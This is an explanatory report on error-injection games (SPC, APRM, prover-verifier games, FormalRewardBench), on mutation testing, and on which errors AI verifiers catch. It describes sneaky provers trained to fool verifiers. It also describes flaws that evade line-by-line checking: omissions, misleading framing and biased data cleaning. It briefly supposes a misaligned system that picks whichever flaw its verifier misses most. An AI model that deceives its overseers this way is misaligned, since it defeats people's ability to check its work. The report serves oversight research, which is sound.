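# Local edits and global flaws: which errors an error-injection game can represent

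## Error-injection games and the difference between local and global errors

An error-injection game is a training or testing set-up in which one party, the perturber, plants errors in correct work and another, the verifier, has to find them. Papers also call the verifier a critic, a judge or a reward model. Either party can be a person or an AI model. AI safety researchers build these games mainly to get verifiers that help people check the work of AI systems, including systems more capable than the people checking them.

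Researchers call the larger problem scalable oversight. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues described it as making effective use of limited human oversight when training AI. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues described it as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote both definitions in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* and add that there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using a scalable oversight method in production.

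### Why people cannot check everything

Part of the problem is the amount of work to review. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, while the company tried to use AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. Each reviewer ended up handling about twice as many changes. Automated review came to cover more changes than human review, and when humans did review, they increasingly approved changes without comment. Reversals and later fixes did not become more frequent, but these counts include only the defects that somebody noticed. The study covers a single company, but *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes the same pressure across organisations, one of which forbids human code review in its instructions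 to AI agents. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm human checkers long before AI output becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

Difficulty is the other part. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked paid contractors to review short pieces of code written by a language model. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent around fifty minutes on each example, but AI critics still caught substantially more of the planted bugs. Developers also train models on human judgements, so errors of judgement made under time pressure end up in the trained system, which is rewarded for work that looks good, as *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) points out.

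The usual answer is to have an AI search for possible errors and a person judge them. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* with a legal contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that it does what the client wanted. A second AI, trained to find flaws in contracts, could point to a few lines, and a person could quickly decide whether those lines are wrong.

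The illustration works for a flaw contained in a few lines, but if the contract lacks a clause the client needed, the second AI has no lines to show.

### Why plant errors

Training or testing an error-finder takes flawed work and an answer key listing its errors. For natural errors, meaning those a model or person made while trying to do the task, the key is the expensive part. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) observe in *FindTheFlaws* that accurately labeling errors in long reasoning takes so much time and money that most oversight experiments have checked only whether a judge accepts or rejects a solution, not whether the judge found the real problem. In those experiments, a judge who rejects a bad report because of one harmless sentence is scored as correct.

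Someone who plants an error by altering a correct figure already knows where the error is and what it consists of. McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert subtle bugs into model-written code and describe each one as if they had caught it in code review. People who then compared several critiques of the same code agreed with one another more often when they had such a description. McAleese and colleagues warn that, on unaltered code, raters may struggle to verify an obscure complaint or notice what a critique has missed, and that many answers contain no serious fault.

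The idea is older than language models. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ three test papers, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors inserted. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, the papers were reports of real trials that journals had already published. Before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper. The researchers could not have calculated that figure from ordinary submissions, because nobody knows how many errors those contain.

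The answer key, however, lists only the errors the perturber inserted. If the original work already contained an error, a verifier that reports it appears to have raised a false alarm. Such errors occur in practice. McAleese and colleagues ran their critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, then had people recheck those in which it reported a problem. In 24% of those cases, the reviewers agreed that the critic had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially.

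### One round of the game

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, built a compact but complete version of the game for mathematics. A round begins with a correct step from a language model's solution to a maths problem. The perturber receives the problem, the earlier steps and the correct step, chooses one of five types of error, and rewrites the step to make it wrong.

A game then needs a validity check to confirm that a planted error really is an error, because a model told to spoil a step may only reword it or change something that nothing else depends on. Chen and colleagues have the model that solved the problem finish it repeatedly from both the original step and the altered one. They keep the pair only if the model reaches the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. McAleese and colleagues instead had contractors vouch in writing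 for the bugs they had planted. In *FormalJudge* (2026), one model planted rule violations in records of AI agents at work, and a stronger model acting as judge confirmed 348 of 376 attempts.

The verifier then receives the altered step, mixed in with unaltered correct steps, and writes a short critique ending in a verdict. If it catches the error, it gains a point and the perturber loses one; if it misses the error, the perturber gains a point and the verifier loses one. Both models train on the results and play another round. The models' initial training used human-labelled steps, but the rounds need no human labels.

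The untouched steps guard against a verifier that objects to everything. Such a verifier has a perfect detection rate, which is the share of errors present that it reports. Only the false-alarm rate, the share of sound work or sound passages that it flags as wrong, shows that it is useless. The two rates tend to rise together. McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones.

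### Five ways to spoil a drug-trial report

Suppose a company has tested a blood-pressure drug on several hundred patients, half of whom took the drug and half a placebo. The company gives the data to an AI agent, a model that works through a task over many steps, running code and reading files. The agent cleans the data, chooses an analysis, runs it, and writes a thirty-page report with a one-page summary. Suppose the report is sound.

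A perturber could spoil the report with one keystroke by changing the daily dose from 5 mg to 50 mg. This is a local edit, meaning a change that is confined to one short passage, step or line and is wrong when read in its context. A verifier can find the error, check it against the trial's protocol, and fix it by deleting a zero.

A global flaw is a defect that no single passage contains. It may lie in what the report omits, in the design, in the emphasis, or in many steps taken together.

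An omission is something the work should contain but does not, while a commission error is wrong content that someone added or altered and that a reader can point to. For example, an agent might exclude forty patients who left a drug trial early and never mention them in the report. If they left because the drug made them dizzy, the remaining patients' results will make the drug look better than it is. A verifier that only checks each line for false statements will pass this report. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* tells reviewers to ask whether follow-up was adequate, which can expose this kind of omission.

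The flaw can also be in the design, as when the agent compares the treated patients with people who declined to join the trial instead of with the placebo group. People who decline may be sicker or healthier than people who join, which could account for any difference in blood pressure. The methods section describes the comparison accurately, and the arithmetic is right. This case resembles a local error because one sentence identifies the comparison group, and a specialist might notice the problem there. But that sentence is true, and rewriting it would not fix the flaw. The agent would have to run the analysis again and change most of the report.

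Misleading framing consists of true statements selected, ordered or worded so that a reader draws a false conclusion. Suppose a drug did no better than the placebo across all patients but lowered blood pressure among women over sixty-five. The report's summary opens with the result for these women, and the overall finding first appears on page nineteen. A fact-checker who goes through the report sentence by sentence finds nothing to correct, but a doctor who reads only the summary prescribes the drug.

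Finally, the flaw can lie in the agent's trajectory, the full sequence of steps, tool calls and messages by which it does the task. While cleaning the data, the agent makes twenty small choices, such as which of two readings to keep, how extreme a value must be to be blamed on a faulty device, and which visit serves as the baseline. A statistician would defend each choice, but all twenty push the result in the drug's favour. If each choice were independent and equally likely to lean either way, the chance of this would be 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. Real choices are not independent, since one honest rule can settle several at once, so the true odds are less extreme. Still, the evidence of bias is in the pattern, and a verifier that examines each choice separately will miss it. The finished report may not show it either. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues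 that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors, and the cleaning choices illustrate why.

Local errors can be serious and hard to find. A tenfold dose could kill someone, while a slightly flattering summary may do no damage. *FormalJudge* reports that simple planted violations, such as a broken budget limit, can be harder to detect than elaborate ones that run over several rounds. Shah and colleagues describe an even harder case from work on debates between AI systems, in which exactly one of an argument's many sub-claims is false and neither debater knows which.

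Global errors can be accidental. An agent may leave out the drop-outs because its instructions didn't mention them. Its data cleaning may be biased because it rechecks disappointing results and accepts welcome ones. Bodkin and colleagues count misunderstood requirements among the accidental flaws that careless reviewers let into their work. Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment, in which a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, from mistakes, in which it does not know it is causing harm. The drug report could be identical in both cases. Intent still matters because a system that is trying to mislead has reason to choose whichever kind of flaw its verifier is worst at finding.

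### Which errors a game can represent

In this report, an error is representable in a given game if the perturber can produce it, the validity check can confirm it, and the game can score the verifier's answer on it. This is a working definition rather than an established term. Whether an error is representable depends on the game, since perturbers may differ in which errors they can produce, and checks in which errors they can confirm.

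The altered dose meets all three conditions with ease. Any language model can add a zero, the protocol confirms that 5 mg was right, and the verifier earns its point by naming the line. Global flaws can fail on each condition separately:

- Production: a perturber that swaps the comparison group has to rework the tables, the text and the conclusions until they agree. If it misses one, it leaves a contradiction behind, and the verifier can win by spotting that local slip without ever questioning the design.
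- Confirmation: the check that Chen and colleagues use depends on a problem with a right final answer. A trial report has none to count, and whether a summary misleads is partly a matter of judgement.
- Scoring: the critics of McAleese and colleagues attach their comments to passages quoted from the work, and a missing paragraph cannot be quoted. If a verifier objects to three of the twenty cleaning choices but never says that they all lean one way, it is unclear how much credit it should get.

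An error that fails any one of these conditions drops out of the game, because the perturber never makes it, the check discards it, or the verifier gains nothing by finding it. It is also left out of the score, so a detection rate of 95% applies only to errors the game can represent. McAleese and colleagues say they did not investigate bugs spread across many lines of a program.

A verifier that reliably catches altered doses may not be reliable at catching missing drop-outs or one-sided cleaning. The BMJ study suggests similar caution even for human experts. Reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error, and over 60% of those who rejected a paper identified it. Yet Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to count on reviewers to detect most major errors, especially those concerning the context of a study. A test made up only of randomisation errors would have overestimated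 how well the same reviewers detect errors in general.

The question becomes harder when the system under oversight is more capable than every participant in the game. Its errors may not resemble those a weaker perturber planted, and a weaker validity check might not have classified them as errors.

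## How perturbers come to make small edits

Most perturbers make local edits because the rules of their games allow little else. Two examples are SPC (Self-Play Critic), from Chen and colleagues, and APRM (Adversarially Trained Process Reward Models), which Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) introduced in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. Each game trains both of its players on mathematics problems and has the perturber rewrite a single step of a correct solution. The games differ mainly in how they confirm that the new step is wrong.

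### SPC: a solver continues from the altered step

Both players in SPC start as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model. Chen and colleagues first trained each for its role using PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 model-written reasoning steps that people had marked as right or wrong. It contains many pairs of steps, one right and one wrong, that continue the same partial solution. GPT-4 wrote accounts of how to turn the right step into the wrong one, and Chen and colleagues trained the perturber, which they call the sneaky generator, on about 13,000 of them. Before the game begins, the perturber has therefore been trained to make errors only by replacing one step.

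Each account starts by picking one of five error types: a logical error, a calculation error, a misunderstanding of the problem's conditions, a wrong rule or formula, or an incorrect approach. The prompt's only example of an incorrect approach is "incomplete solution", although the name suggests a flaw of design. By contrast, when Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o tidy up the critiques used to train the verifier, they told it that an incomplete partial solution "is not an error type". This instruction is sensible because the verifier sees a solution only up to the step in question, but it may also teach the verifier to ignore what is missing.

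During the game, three open models solve problems, and the perturber rewrites steps from their successful solutions. It is prompted to write a step "subtle enough to be easily overlooked". An edit is valid if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. Most edits fail this check. A perturber that had learned its role but not yet played the game defeated a Qwen solver with 21.5% of its edits, and two rounds of play raised this to 33.6%.

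The perturber loses a point if the verifier catches its error or if its edit does no damage. The penalty for harmless edits is essential. When Chen and colleagues left harmless edits out of the training data, only 12.1% of the perturber's edits defeated the solver, a lower rate than before it had played the game.

The players also need to be fairly evenly matched. After one round of training, the perturber fooled the equally trained verifier only 13.2% of the time, and a verifier trained on these games got worse. Chen and colleagues therefore paired the trained perturber with the original verifier, which it fooled 32.5% of the time, and used the games between them for the second round.

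They then tested the verifier on natural errors. ProcessBench contains solutions by twelve language models, in which people have labelled the first error. On an equal mix of right and wrong steps, the verifier's score rose from 70.8% before play to 76.8% after one round and 77.7% after two. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 70.1% with the same prompt, and a distilled version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the same size as the verifier, scored 75.2%. On held-out steps from PRM800K, the verifier improved from 71.0% to 75.8%, while the best rival verifier scored 73.6%.

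These scores average the share of wrong steps that the verifier rejects and the share of right steps that it accepts. Looking at the two shares separately leads to different conclusions. The table gives detection and false-alarm rates, calculated from the published figures, for PRM800K and for DeltaBench, which uses the much longer solutions of reasoning models.

| Verifier | PRM800K: detection rate | PRM800K: false-alarm rate | DeltaBench: detection rate | DeltaBench: false-alarm rate |
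|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before play | 74.2% | 32.2% | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| After round 1 | 86.1% | 40.6% | 49.3% | 31.6% |
| After round 2 | 76.9% | 25.2% | 52.8% | 31.8% |

On PRM800K, two rounds of searching for planted errors raised the detection rate by less than three points, and most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. On DeltaBench, the verifier's detection rate fell, and its average rose only because it flagged fewer correct steps. Reducing false alarms is a real improvement, but it isn't quite what readers would expect from the phrase "error detection".

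The tests are also set up like the game. Chen and colleagues cut off each faulty ProcessBench solution at its first wrong step and asked the verifier about only that step. The errors are natural, but their locations are already marked.

### APRM: a program compares the altered step with a reference

A process reward model is a verifier that scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Juneja and colleagues train one against a perturber, both built on Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model. The perturber has to introduce an error into one step of a reference solution from MATH, a collection of competition problems with worked solutions.

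The rewards differ from SPC's in one important place, the second row below.

| Outcome | Perturber in SPC | Perturber in APRM | Verifier in APRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| New step is wrong, verifier accepts it | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| New step is wrong, verifier rejects it | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| New step is still correct, verifier accepts it | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| New step is still correct, verifier rejects it | −1 | −1 | −1 |

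(In SPC the check removes edits that do no damage before the verifier sees them, so the last two rows are the same case there.)

Both players in APRM also pay a penalty for drifting away from the model they started as. If *U* is a player's expected reward, training maximises

*U* − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀) + *c* · H(π)

Here π is the player's current policy, the probabilities it gives to possible outputs, and π₀ is the policy of the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀. H is entropy, which is higher when the player spreads its probability over many outputs. Both weights, τ and *c*, are 0.01. SPC also penalizes drift, with a weight of 0.1. The penalties keep training stable, but they also keep the perturber close to the kinds of errors its starting model would have produced. Juneja and colleagues prove that their game has an equilibrium, a pair of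 policies that neither player could improve on alone, but they do not claim that training finds it.

No solver takes part in the validity check. A program, which Juneja and colleagues call the oracle, compares the new step with the reference step. It begins by making sure that the two are close:

- The new step must be between half and twice as long as the reference step.
- The two must have a cosine similarity between 0.5 and 0.9. This number comes from a small language model that places sentences with similar meanings near each other, and a score of 1 means that it cannot tell them apart.
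- The edit distance must be at most 0.35. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Juneja and colleagues call the limit on edit distance "Minimality". A preference for small edits is written into the definition of an error.

The oracle then looks for evidence that the new step is wrong. It tests whether the two steps are algebraically equivalent and numerically equal, and checks for division by zero, theorems whose conditions do not hold, and inconsistent units. It also requires the numbers, operators and named things in the two steps to overlap by 50% to 95%. Read literally, the published formula requires every error check to signal an error at once, which an ordinary arithmetic slip could not do. Presumably a check abstains when it has nothing to evaluate, as Juneja and colleagues specify for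 the algebraic and numerical checks.

Juneja and colleagues tested their trained verifier, APRM, by using it to guide other models. A solver writes one step at a time and tries again when the verifier rejects a step. They report that APRM raised accuracy, averaged over five problem sets and four solvers, by 3.4 percentage points over ReST-MCTS, the strongest of the other trained verifiers, and by 4.2 points over the best prompting-only method. The largest reported gain was 5.3 points over ReST-MCTS on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

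These figures need some caution because the averages in the results table do not match the individual scores beside them. Those scores give a mean gain over ReST-MCTS of about 2.3 points, and a gain of about 3.1 on JEEBench. On MATH500, the set most like the training problems, APRM tied with ReST-MCTS for one solver and was slightly behind for the other three. APRM does seem to outperform ReST-MCTS on less familiar problems, but by less than reported.

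The planted errors changed a lot during training. In one problem, a die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all the odd numbers double, and if it is even, all the even numbers halve. The task is to find the chance of rolling a 2 next. After 500 training steps, the perturber miscounted the odd faces. After 3,000, it worked out both versions of the die correctly, found the chance of a 2 on each, and took the plain average, 1/4. Its arithmetic was correct, but it should have used a weighted average, which is 2/9, because an even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one.

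This is about as close to a flawed design as APRM gets, and it still fits inside one step. (The new step also replaces almost all of the original wording, which is hard to square with an edit distance of at most 0.35. Either the limit was looser in practice or the example escaped it.)

The trained verifier's one recurring weakness was accepting steps that applied a theorem without checking its conditions, such as using a test for alternating series on a series whose signs do not alternate from term to term. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their perturber had trouble planting errors of this type.

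### One altered step in both games

Suppose a school buys 12 boxes of 24 pencils and shares them equally among 8 classes. How many pencils does each class get? A correct solution has two steps:

1. 12 boxes of 24 pencils make 12 × 24 = 288 pencils.
2. Each class gets 288 ÷ 8 = 36 pencils.

The perturber receives step 1, chooses "calculation error", and changes 288 to 248. The slip is believable because someone working quickly might calculate 10 × 24 = 240 and then add 2 × 4 instead of 2 × 24. Since 248 also divides evenly by 8, the change doesn't produce a fraction later.

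In SPC, the solver now finishes the problem several times from each version. If it nearly always reaches 36 from the original step and reaches 31 every time from the altered one, the edit passes. If the solver had recalculated 12 × 24 even once and reached 36, the game would have rejected the edit. It would also reject a false remark that no later step depends on, such as "288 pencils, which is 20 dozen", because the solver would still get 36. The verifier then reads the problem and the altered step. If it works out that 12 × 24 is 288 and answers "incorrect", it gains a point and the perturber loses one. If it answers "correct", it loses a point and the perturber gains one.

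In APRM, the oracle compares the two versions of step 1. They have the same length, and one character in fifty has changed, an edit distance of 0.02. They share nine of eleven numbers, operators and nouns, an overlap of 82%. The numerical check detects the change from 288 to 248. Only the cosine similarity is uncertain. It must not exceed 0.9, and two sentences that differ by a single digit could easily score higher. The perturber might then have to reword the sentence slightly as well as change the number. If the edit passes, the perturber gains a point for fooling the verifier and nothing if the verifier catches the error. If the perturber had only swapped the factors and written 24 × 12 = 288, the step would still be correct and the perturber would lose a point.

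Suppose the perturber replaces step 1 with "Each class gets 24 ÷ 8 = 3 pencils from every box." This is correct, and multiplying by 12 gives 36. But 3 differs from the reference's 288, so a program that only compared numbers would mark the step as an error. The closeness filters are there partly to prevent such mislabeling. Comparing a step with a reference makes sense only when both are meant to do the same thing.

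### Three pressures towards small edits

The most obvious restriction is that the perturber may change only one step. It cannot alter two steps so that they support each other, or introduce a false assumption in step 2 and rely on it in step 9. SPC also discards everything after the altered step, so the perturber cannot adjust later steps to fit the change. In the drug-trial report, the equivalent would be rewriting one sentence of the methods section and leaving the tables unchanged.

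The validity check also favors small edits, because it depends on having a correct version close to the edited one. As in a controlled experiment, SPC keeps everything before the altered step the same, so the edit must be what lowered the solver's chances of success. APRM uses the reference step differently, but its check also stops working when the new text differs too much from the old.

SPC's threshold of zero further limits which edits count as errors. An edit that cuts the solver's success from 90% to 40% is clearly harmful, yet it fails the check. Twenty edits that each cut the solver's success by five points could together ruin the solution, but none of them would count as an error on its own. Chen and colleagues chose this threshold to keep their labels clean, and it probably does. As a result, the game contains only errors that reduce the solver's success to zero by themselves.

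Finally, the reward favours changes that are hard to notice. Let *p* be the probability that an edit really is wrong and *q* the probability that the verifier misses it when it is. Leaving out the drift penalty, the perturber's expected reward is

- in SPC: *pq* − (1 − *pq*) = 2*pq* − 1
- in APRM: *pq* − (1 − *p*) = *p*(1 + *q*) − 1

A blatant error has *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, so it gets a reward of −1 in SPC and 0 in APRM. A delicate edit that is wrong only half the time, but fools the verifier 80% of the time when it is wrong, gets −0.2 in SPC and −0.1 in APRM. SPC therefore gives the delicate edit a much higher reward than the blatant one, while APRM gives it a slightly lower one. APRM penalizes obvious mistakes less than SPC does, which may help the perturber early in training. Once a perturber can reliably produce wrong steps, *p* is close to 1 in both games and only *q* is left to improve.

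Neither formula has a term for how much harm an error does or how large the edit is. Small edits do well because they leave the rest of the step intact, which gives the verifier less to notice. The human contractors who planted subtle bugs for McAleese and colleagues had a similar goal.

### Writing the whole solution

An older game sets no limit on how much the perturber writes. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) wanted to train models to write solutions that people can check easily. They trained one model, the prover, in two roles. The helpful role is rewarded for correct solutions that convince a much smaller verifier, and the sneaky role is rewarded for wrong solutions that convince it.

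The sneaky prover, the perturber here, is given a primary-school maths problem but no correct solution to alter, so it writes a complete solution from scratch. A program checks validity simply by comparing the final answer with the known one. This check doesn't require a correct solution to compare against, and an error may run through the whole solution. But the label doesn't identify where the solution went wrong, and faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number counts as correct. The check also works only for problems with known answers, which Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

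The prover writes a batch of solutions to each problem. *V′* is the verifier's score for one solution minus the batch average. In the version that worked best, the sneaky prover receives *V′* for a wrong solution with an above-average score, −*V′* for a correct solution with an above-average score, and −1 for anything else. An unconvincing solution therefore receives the same reward whether it is wrong or correct.

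The sneaky prover's early solutions are a mess. One, to a problem about how many glasses of lemonade a boy has left after selling 60% of them, includes several paragraphs on the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the family lives of women who sell it. The small verifier still gave it a high score. In a problem from a later round, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint covers 400. The sneaky prover's solution is properly set out, and its reasoning is sound except for one division. It gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons when three would be enough.

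Kirchner and colleagues looked for the same trend across many solutions by having GPT-4 rate short portions of each one. The worst portion of a wrong solution stayed very poor in every round while the average portion improved, so the flaws became more concentrated. People with a minute to judge each solution also became worse at spotting the wrong ones. That result comes from a pilot with ten participants, who saw the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues describe it as potentially flawed. The trend has exceptions, such as a late solution that gives November eleven days.

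The sneaky prover's prompt calls for "a subtle flaw", which could explain why its errors are small, but not why they became small over successive rounds. The prover restarted from the same point each round, and only the mix of solutions used to train the verifier changed. Most likely, a verifier trained on more bad solutions was no longer fooled by rambling ones, so the sneaky prover had to keep most of its solution correct. The rules allowed errors spread over many steps, but the reward discouraged them.

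### Wrong proofs, from one character to many lines

If the reward follows whatever the verifier misses, small edits should win only against verifiers that are good at catching larger ones. A benchmark from May 2026 makes it possible to check. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, tested how well language models tell correct proofs from incorrect ones in Lean 4, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a program can verify. Nobody trains in this set-up. The benchmark is a fixed set of 250 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer to the same competition-level theorem, and Claude Opus 4.5 generated the errors in five ways:

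- Single-point changes: the model receives a correct proof and changes one thing, ideally one to three characters, such as swapping the name of one assumption for another.
- Persuasive comments: it takes a proof that a theorem-proving model has already got wrong and adds notes that explain the steps as if they were right.
- Python code: it answers with an ordinary computer program where the task calls for a Lean proof.
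- Forced mistakes: it writes a new proof that contains an error typical of language models, such as applying the wrong lemma.
- Long wrong proofs: it writes an elaborate proof with many intermediate results that nevertheless fails.

Lean checks validity for every strategy except Python code. The correct proof must pass Lean's type checker, and the incorrect one must parse as Lean code but fail the type checker. This guarantee is much firmer than a solver's success rate, and it does not depend on how far the incorrect proof is from the correct one. Only the single-point changes start from a correct proof.

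Ulusan and colleagues showed each model both proofs in both orders and gave credit only if it chose the correct proof both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%. The table gives results for two general-purpose models, two models trained to judge answers, and one trained to write Lean proofs.

| Strategy | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Selene-1-70B (judge) | CompassJudger-14B (judge) | Gödel-V2-32B (prover) |
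|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point changes | 46% | 26% | 44% | 28% | 8% |
| Persuasive comments | 52% | 40% | 44% | 34% | 28% |
| Python code | 72% | 38% | 96% | 100% | 46% |
| Forced mistakes | 50% | 46% | 18% | 12% | 18% |
| Long wrong proofs | 60% | 36% | 20% | 2% | 22% |

Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model tested, had the most trouble with single-point changes. With only 50 pairs per strategy, its 46% is not clearly different from 50% or 52%, but this strategy was also its worst when it scored each proof separately. The separate scoring matters because a side-by-side comparison shows where a single-point change is. Its scores may also be inflated, because it was looking for errors it had generated itself.

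The judge models show the reverse pattern. CompassJudger-14B got 28% of the single-point changes right and 2% of the long wrong proofs. It either preferred the long proof or chose according to which came first. A perturber facing this verifier would earn far more reward from a long, impressive proof than from a changed character, just as the lemonade essay did well against an inexperienced verifier. In SPC and APRM, a perturber couldn't exploit this weakness, because the one-step limit would rule out the long proof before the verifier saw it.

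Still, a long wrong proof need not contain a global flaw. In Ulusan and colleagues' example, the proof establishes two intermediate results correctly but fails on its last line, which calls the wrong command. Replacing that line fixes the proof. The extra length makes the local error harder to find and gives the verifier more to read.

Lean can, however, confirm one kind of error that the other checks handle badly. Its type checker rejects a proof that leaves out a case, even when every line present is correct. The prompt for forced mistakes lists missing cases among the errors to plant. The game can represent an omission in Lean because the theorem states exactly what a complete proof must establish. But Lean checks the proof only against that statement, so if whoever translated the problem into Lean dropped one of its conditions, a proof of the wrong theorem passes.

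## The argument from software testing that small faults stand in for large ones

Software engineers have planted small errors in working programs since the 1970s, and they have an argument for why small errors may stand in for large ones. In their technique, called mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as a `<` replaced by a `>` or a deleted line. Engineers then run the program's existing tests on these copies, called mutants. A test that passes on the original and fails on a mutant has "killed" that mutant. The percentage of mutants that a set of tests kills is its mutation score.

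In the terms of an error-injection game, the mutation tool is the perturber and the tests are the verifier. Engineers want to know whether their tests would expose real faults, but they can't count faults that nobody has found, so they count the mutants their tests catch. This makes sense only if tests that catch small faults also catch large ones. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, claimed that such tests often do, and called this the coupling effect. If something similar holds for AI verifiers, the one-step limit in SPC and APRM does little harm.

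### The two assumptions

The argument also depends on the assumption that a program is either correct or close to one that is. Two years later, the same three researchers and Timothy Budd explained the reasoning in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980), where they call this assumption the competent programmer hypothesis.

Let *P* be the program, *D* the set of test inputs, and Φ the set of programs close to *P*. Suppose that the tests meet two conditions:

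- *P* gives the right answer on every input in *D*.
- Every program in Φ either always behaves exactly like *P* or gives a different answer from *P* on at least one input in *D*.

Suppose that *P* is wrong. By the competent programmer hypothesis, some program *Q* in Φ is right. *Q* cannot always behave like *P*, so the two must differ on some input in *D*. But *P* is right on every input in *D*, so *Q* must be wrong on one of them, which contradicts the assumption that *Q* is right. Therefore *P* is correct.

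Budd and colleagues conclude only that a program that passes is either correct or "pathological", by which they mean that its programmer was not competent or did not understand the task well.

The coupling effect makes the method practical. Φ contains programs that differ from *P* in several places at once, and there are far too many of them to run. If tests that distinguish *P* from every single-change mutant also distinguish it from the rest of Φ, engineers need to run only those mutants.

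Budd and colleagues prove that small faults can stand in for large ones in one simple kind of program, the decision table. A decision table lists yes-or-no conditions and a set of rules, each giving the answers under which the program takes certain actions. A rule can mark a condition as "don't care", and a mutant is a copy of the table with one such entry changed to yes or no. If each rule has its own distinct set of actions, and a few other requirements hold, tests that distinguish the table from all its mutants also distinguish it from every different table with the same conditions and actions, no matter how many entries differ.

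This is a strong result, but it takes the list of conditions as given. If a bank's loan-approval table fails to check whether the applicant is a minor, the theorem does not cover the error, because the correct table has a condition that this one lacks. The proof also depends on the rule about distinct actions. When they dropped that rule, Budd and colleagues found two tables that agree on eight test inputs, enough to kill every mutant of the first table, but differ on another input.

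### A five-line program

The following function returns the smaller of two numbers. It comes from *Lecture 2*, a set of university course notes on mutation testing.

```
int min(int a, int b) {
    if (a < b)
        return a;
    return b;
}
```

The table gives the function's results after one, two or three changes. The right answer is 1 in both columns.

| Version | min(1, 2) | min(2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
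| Original | 1 | 1 |
| `<` becomes `>` | 2 | 2 |
| Line 3 returns `b` | 2 | 1 |
| Line 4 returns `a` | 1 | 2 |
| `<` becomes `>` and line 3 returns `b` | 2 | 1 |
| `<` becomes `>` and line 4 returns `a` | 1 | 2 |
| Line 3 returns `b` and line 4 returns `a` | 2 | 2 |
| All three changes | 1 | 1 |

A test that checks that min(1, 2) returns 1 kills the mutant with `>`. It also kills the double mutant that has `>` and returns `b` on line 3. But it misses the double mutant that has `>` and returns `a` on line 4, because that version always returns its first number, which is correct for this input. The other test, min(2, 1), catches it. A tester trying to kill all three single mutants would already have included that test, since min(1, 2) does not catch the mutant whose only change is on line 4. So the two tests that kill the three single mutants also kill the three double ones. With all three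 changes the function is correct again, because reversing the comparison and swapping the return values cancel out.

No test can distinguish the mutant that replaces `<` with `<=` from the original program. The two versions choose differently only when the numbers are equal, and then they return the same value. Such mutants are mutation testing's version of the harmless edit, and no general procedure can identify all of them. Budd and colleagues show that a method for automatically generating perfect tests would also have to decide whether any two programs in the set Φ are equivalent, which is impossible for most interesting programming languages.

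Suppose the two numbers are blood-pressure readings and the device records 0 when it fails. The function should ignore a 0 and return the other reading, but the programmer forgot to handle this case. Given readings of 0 and 120, it returns 0. The two tests still kill every mutant that replaces `<` with another comparison, apart from the harmless `<=`. The tester gets a high mutation score but no hint to try a 0, because every mutant alters code that the programmer wrote.

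An error-injection game has an advantage over mutation testing when the fault is an omission. Testers have to mutate the program they have, with any omissions it already contains, whereas a perturber starts from work that is supposed to be correct. If the correct function checks for zeros, a perturber can create an omission by deleting the check.

### Do real faults behave like combinations of small ones?

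The earliest evidence came from combining mutants. According to a reader's notes on *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo and colleagues selected more than 22,000 mutants with several changes each, and their tests killed all of them. Later experiments also found coupling between simple and complex mutants. But a complex mutant is still a correct program with a few small changes, and programmers' own mistakes may not be like that.

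Wah's model, described in *The Theory of Composite Faults*, offers a theoretical explanation of why faults rarely hide one another. It treats a program as a chain of independent functions, each of which gives different outputs for different inputs. Correct functions later in the chain can't turn a wrong value back into the right one, so the error reaches the output unless a second fault happens to undo it. Functions in real programs don't always meet this condition. Even `min` gives the same output for many different inputs. *The Theory of Composite Faults* also makes the more basic objection that the coupling effect has no clear definition of a simple fault. It proposes replacing the coupling effect with a stronger version, the composite fault hypothesis, which states that a test that detects a fault on its own will, with high probability, still detect it in combination with others.

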